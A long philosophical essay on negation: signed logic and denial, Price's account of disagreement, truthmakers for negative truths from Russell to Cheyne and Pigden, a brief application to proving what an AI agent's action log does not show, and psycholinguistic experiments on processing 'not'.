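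For much of the twentieth century, most logicians thought Frege had settled the matter. Timothy Smiley, in *Rejection* (1996), and Ian Rumfitt, in *"Yes" and "No"* (2000), reopened it. They agree with Frege that the "not" in an if-clause does not deny anything. But they think it can still get its meaning from its connection with denial, which they state as rules of inference.

Their logic puts a sign in front of each complete sentence. "+A" stands for asserting A, and "−A" for denying it. *Weak Rejection* (Incurvati and Schlöder, 2017) reports Smiley's observation that a person can perform either act by answering his own question. Answering "Is it the case that A?" with "No!" rejects A, while answering "Is it the case that not-A?" with "Yes!" asserts its negation. The minus sign is therefore not another way of writing "not". "Not-A" is a sentence that can go into an if-clause, whereas "−A"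 combines a sentence with the act of denying it, so the logic has no expressions of the form "−(−A)" or "if −A, then B".

The table gives Rumfitt's four rules for negation, which Kürbis (2017) also sets out.

| From | infer | In words |
|---|---|---|
| −A | +not-A | Someone who denies A may assert its negation |
| +not-A | −A | Someone who asserts the negation of A may deny A |
| +A | −not-A | Someone who asserts A may deny its negation |
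| −not-A | +A | Someone who denies the negation of A may assert A |

*Some Comments on Ian Rumfitt's Bilateralism* (Kürbis, 2016) presents two further principles of the system, which link the signs. Under Non-Contradiction, asserting and denying the same sentence is a contradiction. Under Reductio, if a signed sentence leads to a contradiction, one can infer the same sentence with the opposite sign.

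Smiley applied the method to Frege's own example. Let *B* be "The accused was in Berlin" and *M* be "The accused committed the murder".

1. +(if not-*B*, then not-*M*), the first premise
2. −*B*, the second premise: "Was he in Berlin? No."
3. +not-*B*, from line 2
4. +not-*M*, from lines 1 and 3
5. −*M*, from line 4: "Did he commit the murder? No."

Nobody denies anything in line 1, and the sentence in line 2 contains no "not". The step to line 3 closes the gap that Frege found. Frege thought that anyone who accepts the inference must admit that the second premise contains the negative thought, but one statement can follow from another by a rule without being part of it. In *The revival of rejective negation* (2000), Humberstone calls this kind of view rejectivism. He agrees that Frege's argument does not refute it, although he has other doubts about it. According to rejectivists, people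 grasp the difference between assent and dissent before they understand "not", and can then learn the word by learning that assenting to "not A" amounts to dissenting from A.

Frege's point about economy still has some force. The signed derivation takes more steps than his, and the system contains assertion, denial and negation, which he wanted to reduce to two. But Smiley and Rumfitt can reply that only assertion and denial are basic for them, since the rules explain "not". Frege also has two basic notions, assertion and negation, so the disagreement is over which pair explains more.

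The reply also depends on a theory of meaning. Hewitt cites David Ripley's remark that it would be odd to explain negation by denial without also explaining the other logical words by their rules. In the derivation, "not" occurs inside a clause governed by "if", and the rules for "not" alone do not determine what it contributes there. We normally establish a conditional by supposing its if-clause and seeing what follows. On this account, supposing that the accused was not in Berlin would involve supposing a denial that he was. It is not obvious that a person can suppose an act of denial, rather than imagine performing one or suppose that the denied claim is false. Reductio has the same difficulty, because it too starts from a signed sentence that the reasoner merely supposes.

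Mark Textor has objected that even "no" occurs in places where nobody denies anything. A detective might say, "Was he in Berlin? If no, we can let him go." The detective isn't denying that the man was in Berlin, so Geach's point seems to apply to "no" as it does to "not". But defenders of signed logic need only some uses of "no" to be denials, and they can treat the detective's "no" as short for "he was not".

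A different problem comes from the rule that leads from −A to +not-A. Suppose a juror, asked whether the accused was in Berlin, answers "no", meaning only that the prosecution has failed to show it. If we write his answer as −*B*, the rule lets him assert that the accused was not in Berlin, which is more than he meant. The minus sign therefore has to represent rejecting a claim as false, not merely declining to accept it. This brings the rejection version closer to the operator version, because whoever rejects a claim must already distinguish what is false from what is unproved.

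Signed rules do not settle which logic is correct either. In the table, double negation cancels in two steps, from +not-not-A to −not-A and then to +A. Classical logicians accept this result, but intuitionists reject it because they do not think that refuting a claim's negation always proves the claim. Rumfitt wanted to know whether the use of logical words in inference could fix those words' classical meanings. Kürbis argues that only one of Rumfitt's two systems meets Rumfitt's own requirements, and he constructs an intuitionist signed logic that also meets them. In *There is a Logical Negation*, Simonelli finds signed rules useful even for first-degree entailment, a logic that allows statements to be both true and false, or neither. He argues that its negation is the same as classical negation, and that its basic function is to switch between assertion and denial.

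### Price and the man who never disagrees

The rules presuppose that speakers already deny things. Huw Price, in *Why 'Not'?* (1990), explains what denial does for them through a short dialogue in which one speaker has no sense that two claims can be incompatible. This speaker announces that Fred is in the kitchen and sets off to find him there. The second speaker says that Fred is in the garden. The first speaker accepts this but keeps going, because he believes Fred is also in the kitchen. The second speaker then says that the kitchen is "Fred-free". The first speaker believes this too, but replies that Fred is in the kitchen, and that this is what matters.

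The man's trouble is that he does not treat accepting one claim as a reason to give up another. He believes everything his companion tells him, but only adds each new belief to the old ones. The word "Fred-free" does not help him, even though it applies to exactly those rooms that do not contain Fred. A word with the truth table of "not" would not help either, because he would agree that "Fred is in the kitchen" is false and still believe that it is true. Looking in the kitchen would not help, as long as he could believe both that it was empty and that Fred was there.

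On Price's account, speakers need denial so that they can object to a claim, not merely offer something else to believe. A speaker who denies a claim signals that it should not be accepted, but this works only if the listener already sees that he cannot accept a claim and its denial together. *What is a Contradiction?* (Grim, 2004) quotes Price's conclusion that dialogue has a role for an expression whose significance is that "a proposition and its negation cannot both be accepted". Price's version of the law of noncontradiction concerns what speakers can accept, whereas most of the others Grim collects concern which statements can be true or which properties a thing can have.

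This explains why Price puts denial before negation. Two people who disagree about where Fred is have a use for denial long before they have one for conditionals about where he is not. Once they have a conventional way to deny a claim, they can build it into sentences as the word "not" and use it where nobody is denying anything, as in "If Fred is not in the kitchen, try the garden". Putting denial first also fits the fact that "not" leaves open what is true instead. A speaker who knows the kitchen is empty can usefully stop his friend from going there without knowing where Fred is.

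The dialogue is good evidence that nobody could understand "not" without a sense of incompatibility, but weaker evidence that denial has to come first. If the man had this sense, "Fred is in the garden" would have been enough to stop him, without any denial. A denial is more useful when the listener might not notice the conflict. If the speaker says that Fred is in the pantry, the listener may wonder whether the pantry counts as part of the kitchen, but "No, he's in the pantry" makes it clear that the speaker disagrees.

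Price's scene also involves two people, whereas Millikan's man can correct himself alone when he finds that his wound is still open. He needs to notice that his beliefs conflict, but he may not need to perform anything like an act of denial. A defender of Price could say that the man denies his earlier belief to himself, but then denial no longer seems to have a specifically social purpose. A thought experiment also cannot show how negation developed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions recent work by Incurvati and Sbardolini, who use evolutionary game theory to study how adaptive pressures could have led to expressions for denial.

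### Incompatibility in the world and in practice

Price and Millikan agree that "not" depends on an ability to recognise incompatibility, and that a speaker can use the word without knowing which alternative is true. They disagree about what explains incompatibility. Millikan holds that brown excludes blue as a matter of natural law. Price starts from what speakers do when they disagree, and explains the significance of "not" by its role in that practice.

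Suppose a community treated "tall" and "clever" as incompatible, so that its members stopped believing someone was clever once they learned she was tall. On Millikan's account, they would be wrong about the world, because being tall does not exclude being clever. If speakers' practice fully explained incompatibility, it would be hard to say what they had got wrong. But Price does not treat the practice as a game with arbitrary rules. According to Kürbis, he characterises beliefs by the difference they make to what speakers do. The members of this community would pass over clever people when they needed help with hard problems, and would be worse off as a result.

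But this answer relies on the fact that tall people can be clever. Similarly, the man looking for Fred has a practical reason to choose between the kitchen and the garden because he cannot walk to both at once and Fred is not in both. Price can explain how speakers come to mark incompatibility, but not why human bodies are never in two rooms at a time. Millikan starts with that kind of fact, but she cannot say why it holds without an account of natural necessity, which her theory lacks. Someone could combine the two views by holding that the world determines which claims exclude each other, and using conversation to explain why people have a word for incompatibility.

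Grim proposes a "not" that begins from properties, as Millikan's does. The properties that are incompatible with a given property form its exclusionary class. In this sense, "The Empire State Building is not less than ten inches high" means that the building has some property that excludes being less than ten inches high. Grim can say this without knowing whether the building is 1,250 or 1,251 feet tall, or whether its height changes in a stiff wind. He claims only that such a word would be useful, not that the English "not" has this meaning.

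In *An Argument for Minimal Logic*, Kürbis (2019) considers the proposal that negation rests on a basic incompatibility between things in the world. In his version, the negation of A is the least that is incompatible with A. He argues that if this account is correct, so is minimal logic, which is weaker than both classical and intuitionist logic. In minimal logic, double negation does not cancel, and a contradiction does not imply every other statement. If he is right, logic alone would not let us infer "John's eyes are blue" from "It is not the case that John's eyes are not blue".

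Philosophers who start from practice disagree about whether denial or incompatibility comes first. In *Assertion and Denial, Commitment and Entitlement, and Incompatibility (and some consequence)* (2008), Restall compares Price's approach and his own with that of Robert Brandom, who tracks what speakers are committed to and what they are entitled to claim. For Brandom, two claims are incompatible if commitment to one takes away entitlement to the other, so he can define incompatibility without a separate act of denial. Restall points out that both approaches can distinguish A from "A is warranted", which is the distinction the juror needs.

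### What denial explains, and how it guides action

The denial view works best for claims about existence. We can explain "There is no hippopotamus in the room" without positing a special opposite of existence or listing what is in the room. A person who understands the claim that there is a hippopotamus in the room can reject it, and the negated sentence means the same whether the room is full or empty.

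Treating "not" as denial also deals easily with "Seven is not green". Aristotle held that a number can be neither white nor not-white, because "not-white" ascribes a property to a thing that has no colour. Someone who simply denies that seven is white ascribes nothing to it. The operator version gives the same result if "Seven is green" is false. But some logicians think it is neither true nor false, and they have to choose between two kinds of "not". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, choice negation leaves such a sentence without a truth value, while exclusion negation makes it true. A person who merely rejects the claim that seven is green can put off that choice. The case is harder for Grim's account of "not", because he holds that families of terms apply only to certain things. Colours exclude one another in things that can have colours, but the whole family does not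 apply to sizes, prices and celebrations.

The denial view explains very simply how someone can say that John's eyes are not blue without knowing their colour. This is a less decisive advantage, because an account of "not" based on incompatible properties can explain it too. Grim's example of the Empire State Building shows that such an account requires only that the building have some property incompatible with the one being negated.

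It is harder to explain what a denial tells its hearer. Grim raises the question in a discussion of Graham Priest, who believes that some contradictions are true. When Priest answers a claim by asserting its negation, his opponent cannot be sure that he disagrees, since Priest might accept both. Priest says that he can make his disagreement clear by denying the claim instead. Grim asks what we accept when we accept Priest's denial, and what we learn if he turns out to be right. Any answer would give the content of the denial, and that content would have to exclude the claim in the way Priest says a negated sentence cannot.

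The same question arises for people who believe no contradictions. Suppose Ann and Ben are standing outside the room. Ann used to think there was a hippopotamus inside, but she learned that her informant was guessing and now has no opinion. Ben believes there is no hippopotamus. Ben can walk in, but Ann should look first. If a denial only removed a belief, everyone who accepted "There is no hippopotamus in the room" would end up with no opinion, like Ann, but they normally end up believing there isn't one, like Ben.

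This difference is easy to overlook in Price's dialogue because the speaker also mentions the garden. A denial would stop the man from going to the kitchen, and he would learn from the positive claim where to go instead. Ben has no such positive claim to guide him. He acts on the negative belief itself, and he succeeds because of how the room is.

On the operator version, Ben's belief is true only if there is no hippopotamus in the room, and in this respect he is safe exactly when his belief is true. This is correct, but because it describes his success using the word "no", it does not identify anything about the room that his safety depends on. The rejection version explains even less, since Ben's safety does not depend on whether anyone has rejected a claim. Similarly, a user who accepts an agent's denial that it deleted her file may decide not to restore a backup. Whether she regrets this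 depends on what happened to the file, which the agent's denial did not affect.

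## What makes a negative statement true

Ben can safely walk into the room because of how the room is, but the denial view does not tell us what it is about the room that makes his belief true. The philosopher George Molnar set out the difficulty in *Truthmakers for Negative Truths*, which appeared in 2000, after his death. He listed four claims, each of them plausible:

1. The world is everything that exists.
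2. Everything that exists is positive.
3. Some negative claims about the world are true.
4. For every true claim about the world, something that exists makes it true.

Molnar suspected that these claims could not all be true. But Kürbis (2018), in *Molnar on Truthmakers for Negative Truths*, points out that they do not contradict one another. They imply only that negative truths have positive truthmakers, and claims 2 and 4 are enough for that. Let *Ex* stand for "x exists", *Px* for "x is positive", *Cx* for "x is a true claim about the world", *Nx* for "x is a negative claim" and *Txy* for "y makes x true":

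- ∀x(Ex → Px)
- ∀x(Cx → ∃y(Txy ∧ Ey))
- Therefore, ∀x((Cx ∧ Nx) → ∃y(Txy ∧ Py))

Claim 3 adds that some negative statements are true, so the conclusion has cases to apply to. Claim 1 matters only if claim 4 means that the truthmaker must be in the world.

We need a further premise to derive a contradiction. Kürbis suggests, for example, that if something positive makes a claim true, then some positive claim is equivalent to it. This would rule out negative truths that have no positive equivalent. Kürbis thinks the premise may be hard to deny, because it would be surprising if only negative statements could describe certain positive states. But we have a reason to deny it, since John's eyes being brown may make "John's eyes are not blue" true even though "brown" and "not blue" are not equivalent.

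Positive truthmakers are harder to find for "There is no hippopotamus in the room". The things in the room don't rule out a hippopotamus unless we add that nothing else is in the room. Cheyne and Pigden point out in *Negative Truths from Positive Facts* that, by claim 4, this addition needs a truthmaker too.

Rowe (2018), in *Truthmaker theory and naturalism*, divides the replies to Molnar into those that treat the four claims as consistent, those that drop the demand for truthmakers, and those that accept negative entities. Cheyne and Pigden keep all four claims. David Lewis gave up claim 4, as does Stephen Mumford in *Absence and Nothing*. Russell, Armstrong and C. B. Martin gave up claim 2. Demos accepted claim 2 but thought that negated sentences really assert something positive, so Cheyne and Pigden count him as rejecting claim 3. Claim 1 has also had opponents. According to Molnar,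 Alexius Meinong and the young Russell thought that there was more to being than existence, which would allow things that do not exist to make negative truths true.

### Demos and Russell on incompatibility

Russell recalled that he nearly caused a riot when he argued for negative facts at Harvard. Raphael Demos, one of his students there, later defended the opposite view in *A Discussion of A Certain Type of Negative Proposition* (1917). Demos had questioned acquaintances who had never thought about the matter. They agreed almost unanimously that they had never encountered a negative fact, and that whatever they knew through negative sentences was really positive, though they could not explain how. This is weak evidence because it is unclear what they would have counted as encountering a negative fact. For example, someone who finds no milk in the fridge sees only shelves and jars but still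 learns that there is no milk, and it is unclear whether they would have counted that.

On Demos's account, "not-p" means that some true proposition is an opposite of p:

- not-p if and only if ∃q(q is true ∧ q opposes p)

For Demos, if John is at the store, "John is not at home" refers to the proposition that he is at the store, without mentioning it. Demos compares this with referring to a man as "a servant of Y" without knowing who he is. Similarly, someone who hears that a child is not over twelve learns something about the child's age without learning what it is. Unlike Millikan, Demos applies "not" to the whole claim. He points out that "X is not to the right of Y" has no simple predicate for "not" to modify.

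Russell replied to Demos in *Lecture 3* of his 1918 series on logical atomism. He first objected that Demos had to treat incompatibility as an objective fact, which was hardly simpler than accepting negative facts. By "p is incompatible with q", Russell meant only that p and q are not both true. Logicians write this as p/q and can define "not-p" as p/p, since a claim incompatible with itself in this sense is false.

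If Demos had meant the same thing by "opposes", his definition would have been circular. When q is true, p/q is true exactly when p is false, so "some true proposition opposes p" would mean only that p is false. He therefore needed a stronger relation. The claims that John is at home and that John is at the store are opposites because he cannot be in both places. The claim that it is raining in Lima is not an opposite of either, even if it is true and John is out. Demos said that opposites are never both true, but he treated opposition as basic and refused to define it this way. Cheyne and Pigden find that unconvincing, because they do not see what the incompatibility of two claims could be except that they cannot both be true.

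Russell also objected that facts are never incompatible, since all of them obtain. He held that only propositions can be incompatible, and he did not think an inventory of the world would include propositions. This objection has less force against Millikan, who holds that properties exclude each other, because properties such as brown and blue eye color are part of the world in a way that propositions, on Russell's view, are not.

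His third objection was that the absence of a hippopotamus from the room could not consist merely in every part of the room being full of something else. But Demos had explicitly set aside general negative claims, such as "No man shall escape death". The hippopotamus sentence is arguably one of these, because it concerns anything that might be in the room. If so, the objection shows that Demos's account is incomplete, but not that it is wrong about where John is.

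Russell's argument for negative facts was that a false statement must be false because of some fact. "Socrates is alive" is false, and the simplest candidate for that fact is that Socrates is not alive. The argument also applies to the denial view. Russell noted that even if "Socrates is not alive" only expresses disbelief, something in the world has to make the disbelief true.

In 1918 Russell was only "inclined" to believe in negative facts. He accepted them outright a year later but argued against them in the 1940s. When a member of his audience asked him to define a negative fact, he answered that no general definition was possible if negativeness was ultimate. *Trouble for Truthmakers*, a thesis on the dispute, argues that negative facts face the same difficulties that Russell found in Demos's position. Incompatibility could be one of them. The fact that a piece of chalk is not red can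 make "The chalk is not red" true only if it rules out the chalk's being red, so Russell needs a kind of exclusion as much as Demos does.

Cheyne and Pigden object instead that Demos gets the meaning of negated sentences wrong. Someone who says that the footballer James Hird does not play for the Sydney Swans is not talking about a true proposition that is incompatible with his playing for them. This is a good objection to Demos's definition, but Hird's playing for another club could still be what makes the sentence true. Cheyne and Pigden themselves accept that positive facts can rule out the falsehood of negative claims.

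### Totality facts and absences

If every negative truth had its own negative fact, the room would contain one for the missing hippopotamus, another for the missing rhinoceros, and so on without end. Armstrong tried to replace them with a single kind of fact. Suppose the room contains only a desk and two philosophers. These three things together stand in a certain relation to the property of being a thing in the room, namely that they are all the things that have it. Armstrong calls this relation totality, and the fact that it holds is a totality fact. In symbols, it guarantees that:

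- ∀x(x is in the room → x = the desk ∨ x = the first philosopher ∨ x = the second philosopher)

Since none of the three is a hippopotamus, there is no hippopotamus in the room. The same fact also excludes rhinoceroses and grand pianos.

The need for such a fact also arises outside negated sentences. In *The Philosophy of Logical Atomism*, Russell imagines someone who has chronicled every particular fact in the universe. He says the description would still be incomplete without the statement that these are all the particular facts there are.

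The most common objection to totality facts is that they are themselves negative, since "these are all" means that there are no more. Armstrong accepted this, writing, "Limits, if not absences, are ontological realities." He could still claim that his view requires fewer negative facts. But a reader who rejected Russell's view on the grounds that nothing in the world is negative has no reason to prefer Armstrong's. Dodd (2007), in *Negative truths and truthmaker principles*, argues that neither totality facts nor absences can make negative statements true.

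Martin took absences to be real features of the world. On this view, the absence of hippopotamuses from the room makes true Ben's belief that there are none in it. Unlike a totality fact, which concerns everything in the room, this absence concerns only hippopotamuses, and Ben's safety depends only on whether any are there. But this may only name what we wanted to understand. Cheyne and Pigden also wonder how large an absence is, since an absence of hippopotamuses would have to affect the whole room, and an absence of unicorns the whole universe.

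Absences often seem to cause things, as when a plant dies because nobody waters it. If they do, that is a good reason to believe in them. Brenner (2024), in a review of *Absence and Nothing*, describes Mumford's worry that counting absences as causes produces too many causes. Julius Caesar did not water the plant either, so his failure would also have helped to kill it. Mumford thinks no principled rule separates the gardener's omission from Caesar's. He accepts that we can explain the plant's death by saying that nobody watered it, but denies that this explanation refers to an absence that acted on the plant.

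### The room as it was

Cheyne and Pigden think they can explain what makes negative statements true without totality facts or absences. Their example is that there was no hippopotamus in Room S223 at the University of Sydney when they presented their paper there on 4 July 2005. They claim that one large positive fact, the room as it actually was, makes this true. If there had been a hippopotamus in the room, the room would have been different, so that fact would not have existed.

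They find a mistake in the argument for totality facts. A truthmaker has to guarantee that a statement is true, but our description of the truthmaker does not have to entail the statement. So the fact that a description of the room entails that there is no hippopotamus only if we add "and that is all" does not show that the room itself needs something extra. This is why they name the fact, as "the room as it actually was", instead of describing it. Russell would have objected that facts can only be asserted or denied, not named.

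A critic can accept that point about descriptions and still ask why the fact would not have existed if there had been a hippopotamus. Perhaps everything in the room could have been the same, with a hippopotamus added. Cheyne and Pigden can reply, as Millikan could, that a hippopotamus would have had to displace something.

The reply is less convincing for larger cases. Cheyne and Pigden imagine a universe in which Tom, Dick and Harry are the only men and all three are mortal. They concede that the three men and their mortality do not make "All men are mortal" true, because the immortal alchemist Nicholas Flamel might also have existed. They therefore appeal to the state of the entire universe, which would have been different if it had contained Flamel. But if Flamel could have existed alongside Tom, Dick and Harry, it is unclear why he could not have existed alongside everything else in their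 universe. If the answer is that the state of the universe includes the fact that nothing else exists, then it seems to contain Armstrong's totality fact.

Josh Parsons raised a related objection. Pigden's thumbnail is a certain distance from the president's desk in the White House, so the thumbnail "as it actually is" could not exist without the desk. The thumbnail would then make it true that the desk exists. Cheyne and Pigden accept this consequence but consider it harmless, because smaller facts are enough to make most truths true. Their critics can reply that it shows the phrase "as it actually is" can include much more than it seems to. *Truthmakers for Negatives* (Pagès 2009) nevertheless defends their proposal. Cheyne and Pigden argue that if we have to choose between something large and something strange, we should choose the large thing, since we already know that the universe exists.

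### Truths that need no truthmaker

Lewis thought that "There are no unicorns" is true because nothing exists that would make it false, and that it is a mistake to look for something whose existence makes it true. He replaced claim 4 with the weaker requirement that if a statement is true in one possible world and false in another, the two worlds must differ in what exists, or in the properties and relations of what exists. A world with unicorns differs from ours because it contains unicorns, so our world does not also have to contain something that the other lacks.

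Cheyne and Pigden argue against exempting negative truths from the demand for truthmakers. "There are tables in the room, but no hippopotami" is partly positive, but the tables cannot guarantee its truth, since the room could have contained both. Many truths are partly negative even though they contain no negative word. In an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, she owes her grocer money because she ordered potatoes and he delivered them. But she would owe him nothing if an admirer had secretly paid the bill, or if the exchange had been a scene in an amateur film. Her debt therefore depends partly on certain things not having happened.

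This is a problem for anyone who exempts negative truths but still wants a truthmaker to guarantee every other truth. Lewis's weaker requirement avoids it, because a world in which someone paid Anscombe's bill differs from one in which nobody did, and that difference is enough to explain why she owes money only in the second. The drawback is that we can't point to anything in particular that makes some truths true. Molnar called doing without truthmakers "ontological frivolousness", although he admitted that we might have to accept it. In *How negative truths are made true*, Griffith (2015) looks for a middle position, on which reality makes negative truths true in a different way from positive ones.

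Mumford's first solution was that there are no negative truths. On that view, it is false that there is a hippopotamus in the room, but it is not true that there isn't one. In *Absence and Nothing*, he instead treats basic negative truths as denials. To say that there is no hippopotamus in the room is to deny that there is one, and a denial can be correct without a truthmaker because it does not aim at truth. He also treats "These are the only philosophers in the room" as a denial that there are more, rather than a report of a totality fact.

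According to Brenner, Mumford allows a person to deny a claim merely by withholding judgement about it. Brenner objects that a rock, which never affirms anything, would then deny everything. This weak sense would also count Ann, who has no idea whether there is a hippopotamus in the room, as denying that there is one. If we use the stronger sense, in which Ben denies that there is a hippopotamus, his denial is correct only if the room contains none. Mumford can say, with Lewis, that this requires no additional entity. But then it is Lewis's requirement that connects the denial with the room.

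### Four actions in ten minutes

The dispute has a practical counterpart in the records of AI agents. Suppose an agent works from 10:00 to 10:10, and its action record has four entries: it read a settings file, ran some tests, wrote a report and stopped. Call these actions *a*₁ to *a*₄, and suppose that none of them involved deleting anything. It does not follow that the agent deleted nothing, because all four entries could be accurate even if it had also done something else. The conclusion follows if we add a completeness claim:

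- ∀x(x is an action of the agent between 10:00 and 10:10 → x = *a*₁ ∨ x = *a*₂ ∨ x = *a*₃ ∨ x = *a*₄)

The assumption that none of the four actions involved a deletion could be false. Test programs often create temporary files and delete them afterwards, so "ran some tests" may describe an action that included deletions.

The completeness claim is also stronger than a user needs. A record is complete if it contains every action of the kind in question over the period in question. If the user wants to know only about deletions, the record can omit other actions as long as it includes every deletion. If such a record contains no deletions, none occurred in that period. What anyone may infer from a missing entry when the record might be incomplete is a separate problem.

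A defender of the positive-state view cannot avoid the completeness claim by treating the ten minutes as we treated the regions of the room, because actions do not exclude one another as bodies do. An agent can run tests and delete a file at the same time, so what it was doing at each moment need not have ruled out a deletion. Armstrong once asked his readers to pretend that none of Theaetetus's positive properties was incompatible with flying, so that only a totality fact could make it true that he was not flying. Cheyne and Pigden answered that a man sitting on a bench talking to Socrates cannot be flying. Armstrong's assumption is much closer to being true of the agent, since hardly anything in its record is incompatible with a deletion.

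If the agent could carry out only one command at a time, its commands would exclude one another, but we would still have to account for the gaps between them. The last entry, "stopped", helps less than it seems to, because it combines the claim that the agent was running with the claim that it no longer is. Russell gave a similar answer when someone asked him whether "Socrates is dead" was positive or negative. He said it combined "Socrates was alive" and "Socrates is not alive".

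The philosophers disagree about what makes the completeness claim true. Armstrong would cite a totality fact about the agent's actions, and Cheyne and Pigden would cite the ten minutes as they actually were. For Lewis, it is enough that there was no further action. They all agree that the four actions alone do not make it true.

### Deleting a file and reading it

Establishing that "the agent did not delete the file" does not always require a complete record of the agent's actions. If the file existed at every moment from 10:00 to 10:10, nobody deleted it during that time. Its continuous existence is a definite, positive state of the file, rather than of the agent, and it excludes a deletion much as John's eyes being brown excludes their being blue. Knowing only that the file existed at 10:10 gives weaker support, since someone may have deleted and then restored it.

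Reading is different because it can leave the file unchanged. If the file is still there at 10:10 with the same contents, the agent could have read it once, many times or never. Some computers record when someone last opened a file, but we can infer from such a record that nobody read the file only if the computer records every reading, which is another completeness claim.

The difference depends on more than the verb. If the file was on a disconnected drive in a locked drawer for the whole ten minutes, the agent could not have read it, and the drive's location is a positive state. If the agent could have deleted and restored the file several times a second, periodic checks that found the file there would not establish that it had been there throughout.

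| Negated statement | State that would exclude what it denies | What we still have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| John's eyes are not blue | His eyes are brown | Nothing about other things |
| There is no hippopotamus in the room | Something else fills each region of the room | These are all the regions |
| The agent did not delete the file | The file existed throughout the period | The file was there between checks as well |
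| The agent did not read the file | Usually none, though a disconnected drive would do | Without such a state, that the record includes every reading |

The positive-state view therefore works well for some negated statements about agents and less well for others. When the file still exists, its existence makes it true that the agent did not delete it. When there is no such state, a defender of the view could appeal to the agent's whole history over the ten minutes. In Millikan's terms, the range would contain possible histories, and "The agent did not read the file" would mean that the actual history was one that excludes reading it. But a history of four actions excludes a fifth only if it includes the condition that there were no others. The view would then depend on a totality fact, which Millikan rejects, or on something like Cheyne and Pigden's large positive fact, which may itself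 contain a totality fact.

The denial view can give "The agent did not delete the file" and "The agent did not read the file" the same kind of meaning. Each says that a certain action did not occur, and Lewis's requirement explains how each can be true without a special truthmaker. But the denial view does not by itself explain why looking at the file helps a user check the first statement and is nearly useless for checking the second. A user worried about losing the file can look for a state that excludes a deletion, while one worried that the agent read something private in it will usually have to depend on a record that includes every reading.

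## How people and language models encode "not"

Someone who reads "The door was not open" can work out that the door was closed, but she may not do so while reading and may never think of a closed door. She might instead think of an open door and mark that thought as false.

Mayo, Schul and Burnstein (2004), in *"I am not guilty" vs "I am innocent"*, describe two ways a reader might encode "not". In the fusion model, the reader merges "not" with the word it negates and stores a single positive idea, so "Tom is not guilty" becomes "Tom is innocent". In the schema-plus-tag model, the reader stores "Tom is guilty" with a tag marking it as false, and may later forget the tag.

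The fusion model loosely resembles the positive-state view, and the schema-plus-tag model loosely resembles the denial view. Fusion requires a specific opposite, such as innocence, whereas Millikan says only that "not blue" maps onto some colour that excludes blue. She also makes no claim about what readers picture.

### Checking sentences against pictures

In 1972 Herbert Clark and William Chase reported four experiments in which they timed people judging whether sentences like "Star isn't above plus" were true of a picture. They proposed that people translate both the sentence and the picture into simple propositions, then compare the two in a series of steps, each adding to the response time.

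On this account, a reader compares the picture with the part of the sentence that "not" applies to, then reverses her answer because of the "not". Suppose the picture shows a star above a plus sign and the reader starts from the answer "true".

| Sentence | Correct answer | Does the part without "not" match the picture? | Changes of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The star is above the plus | true | yes | none |
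| The plus is above the star | false | no | one, for the mismatch |
| The star is not above the plus | false | yes | one, for "not" |
| The plus is not above the star | true | no | two |

The last sentence should therefore take longer than the one before it, even though it is true. *Processing negated sentences with contradictory predicates* (Kaup, Lüdtke and Zwaan, 2006) reports that people find true positive sentences easier to verify than false ones, but usually find false negative sentences easier than true ones. A reader who converted "is not above" into "is below" should instead find the true negative sentence easier, because "The plus is below the star" matches the picture directly. Clark and Chase concluded that their participants did not make this conversion.

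In other experiments of this kind, by contrast, people verified true sentences faster than false ones, with or without "not". Timing seems to be one reason for the difference. In *Pictorial Encoding of Sentences in Sentence-Picture Comparison*, Tversky (1975) found that people encode a sentence in words when they see it together with the picture, but encode it as an image when the picture comes later. Someone who has to wait can use the time to work out what the picture should look like.

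People also differ from one another, even within a single experiment, so neither model describes how everyone handles "not". Mathews, Hunt and MacLeod (1980), in *Strategy Choice and Strategic Training in Sentence-Picture Verification*, let participants read each sentence for as long as they liked before they saw the picture. Some spent longer on the negative sentences and then verified them quickly, with true ones faster than false ones. They had apparently worked out the arrangement each sentence implied before the picture appeared. Others read quickly but took longer over the picture, and their times fitted Clark and Chase's account.

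### From an open door to a closed one

Checking a sentence against a picture is an unusual task that may encourage people to keep the sentence's wording in mind. Kaup and colleagues therefore designed an experiment that didn't ask anyone to judge whether a sentence was true. At the Berlin University of Technology, 112 students read German sentences such as "The door was open" and "The door was not open". They then saw a picture of an open or closed door and named the object aloud as quickly as they could. The right word was "door" in either case, so a student who named a closed door faster than an open one after reading "The door was not open" probably already had a closed door in mind.

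Half of the students saw the picture 750 milliseconds after the sentence, and half saw it after 1,500 milliseconds. At the shorter delay, students named the picture faster if it matched a positive sentence, but they were no faster if it showed the state implied by a negative one. At the longer delay, the pattern reversed. Students named a closed door faster after reading "The door was not open," but positive sentences no longer sped them up. Kaup and colleagues had thought the effect of positive sentences might fade, because earlier research suggested that readers do not keep what they have understood active for long.

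This is good evidence that readers of such sentences come to represent a closed door, and that they need more than 750 milliseconds to do so. It does not show that they pictured an open door first, because at 750 milliseconds they might not have pictured any door yet.

Other work by the same group provides evidence for an earlier stage. In one experiment, people read "There was no eagle in the sky" or "There was no eagle in the nest" and then decided whether the sentence had mentioned the object in a picture. After the sentence about the sky, they recognised an eagle faster if its wings were outstretched, and after the one about the nest, they were faster if its wings were folded. In another experiment, people read "The elephant is not above the giraffe" and then saw a picture. If the picture followed at once, they responded faster when the elephant *was* above the giraffe. If it followed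 after 1,500 milliseconds, they were not reliably faster with either animal on top.

Kaup and colleagues chose doors for their later study partly because a door that is not open must be closed, whereas an elephant that is not above a giraffe may be next to it. Their clearest evidence that readers move on to the actual state therefore comes from sentences that leave only one possibility. The eagle sentence is closer to "There is no hippopotamus in the room". A reader can picture the eagle in flight, but the only alternative the sentence describes is a sky without an eagle.

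Two studies of longer sentences suggest that readers keep track of the actual situation. After "Mary bakes bread but no cookies", the cookies were less available in readers' minds than the bread. But after "Elizabeth burns the letters but not the photographs", the photographs were no less available than the letters. Elizabeth still has her photographs, while Mary has no cookies. If negation suppressed whatever it applied to, the photographs would have been less available too.

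### "Not tidy" and "not romantic"

Mayo and colleagues suspected that how people encode a negated word depends on whether the word has a ready opposite. "Not tidy" can become "messy", but "not romantic" has no one-word equivalent. They suggest that someone asked for examples of John's not being romantic will think of romantic gestures and negate them, as in "he never brings flowers" or "he forgets the anniversary".

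In their experiment, 51 students read descriptions in Hebrew, such as "Tom is not a tidy person". They then read a sentence about Tom's behaviour and judged whether it fitted the description ("Tom forgets where he left his car keys"), conflicted with it ("Tom's clothes are folded neatly in his closet"), or did neither. Hebrew suited the experiment because, according to Mayo and colleagues, it has no prefixes like "un-", so speakers negate a trait by putting a separate word in front of it. Because longer sentences take longer to judge, another 24 students provided baseline times.

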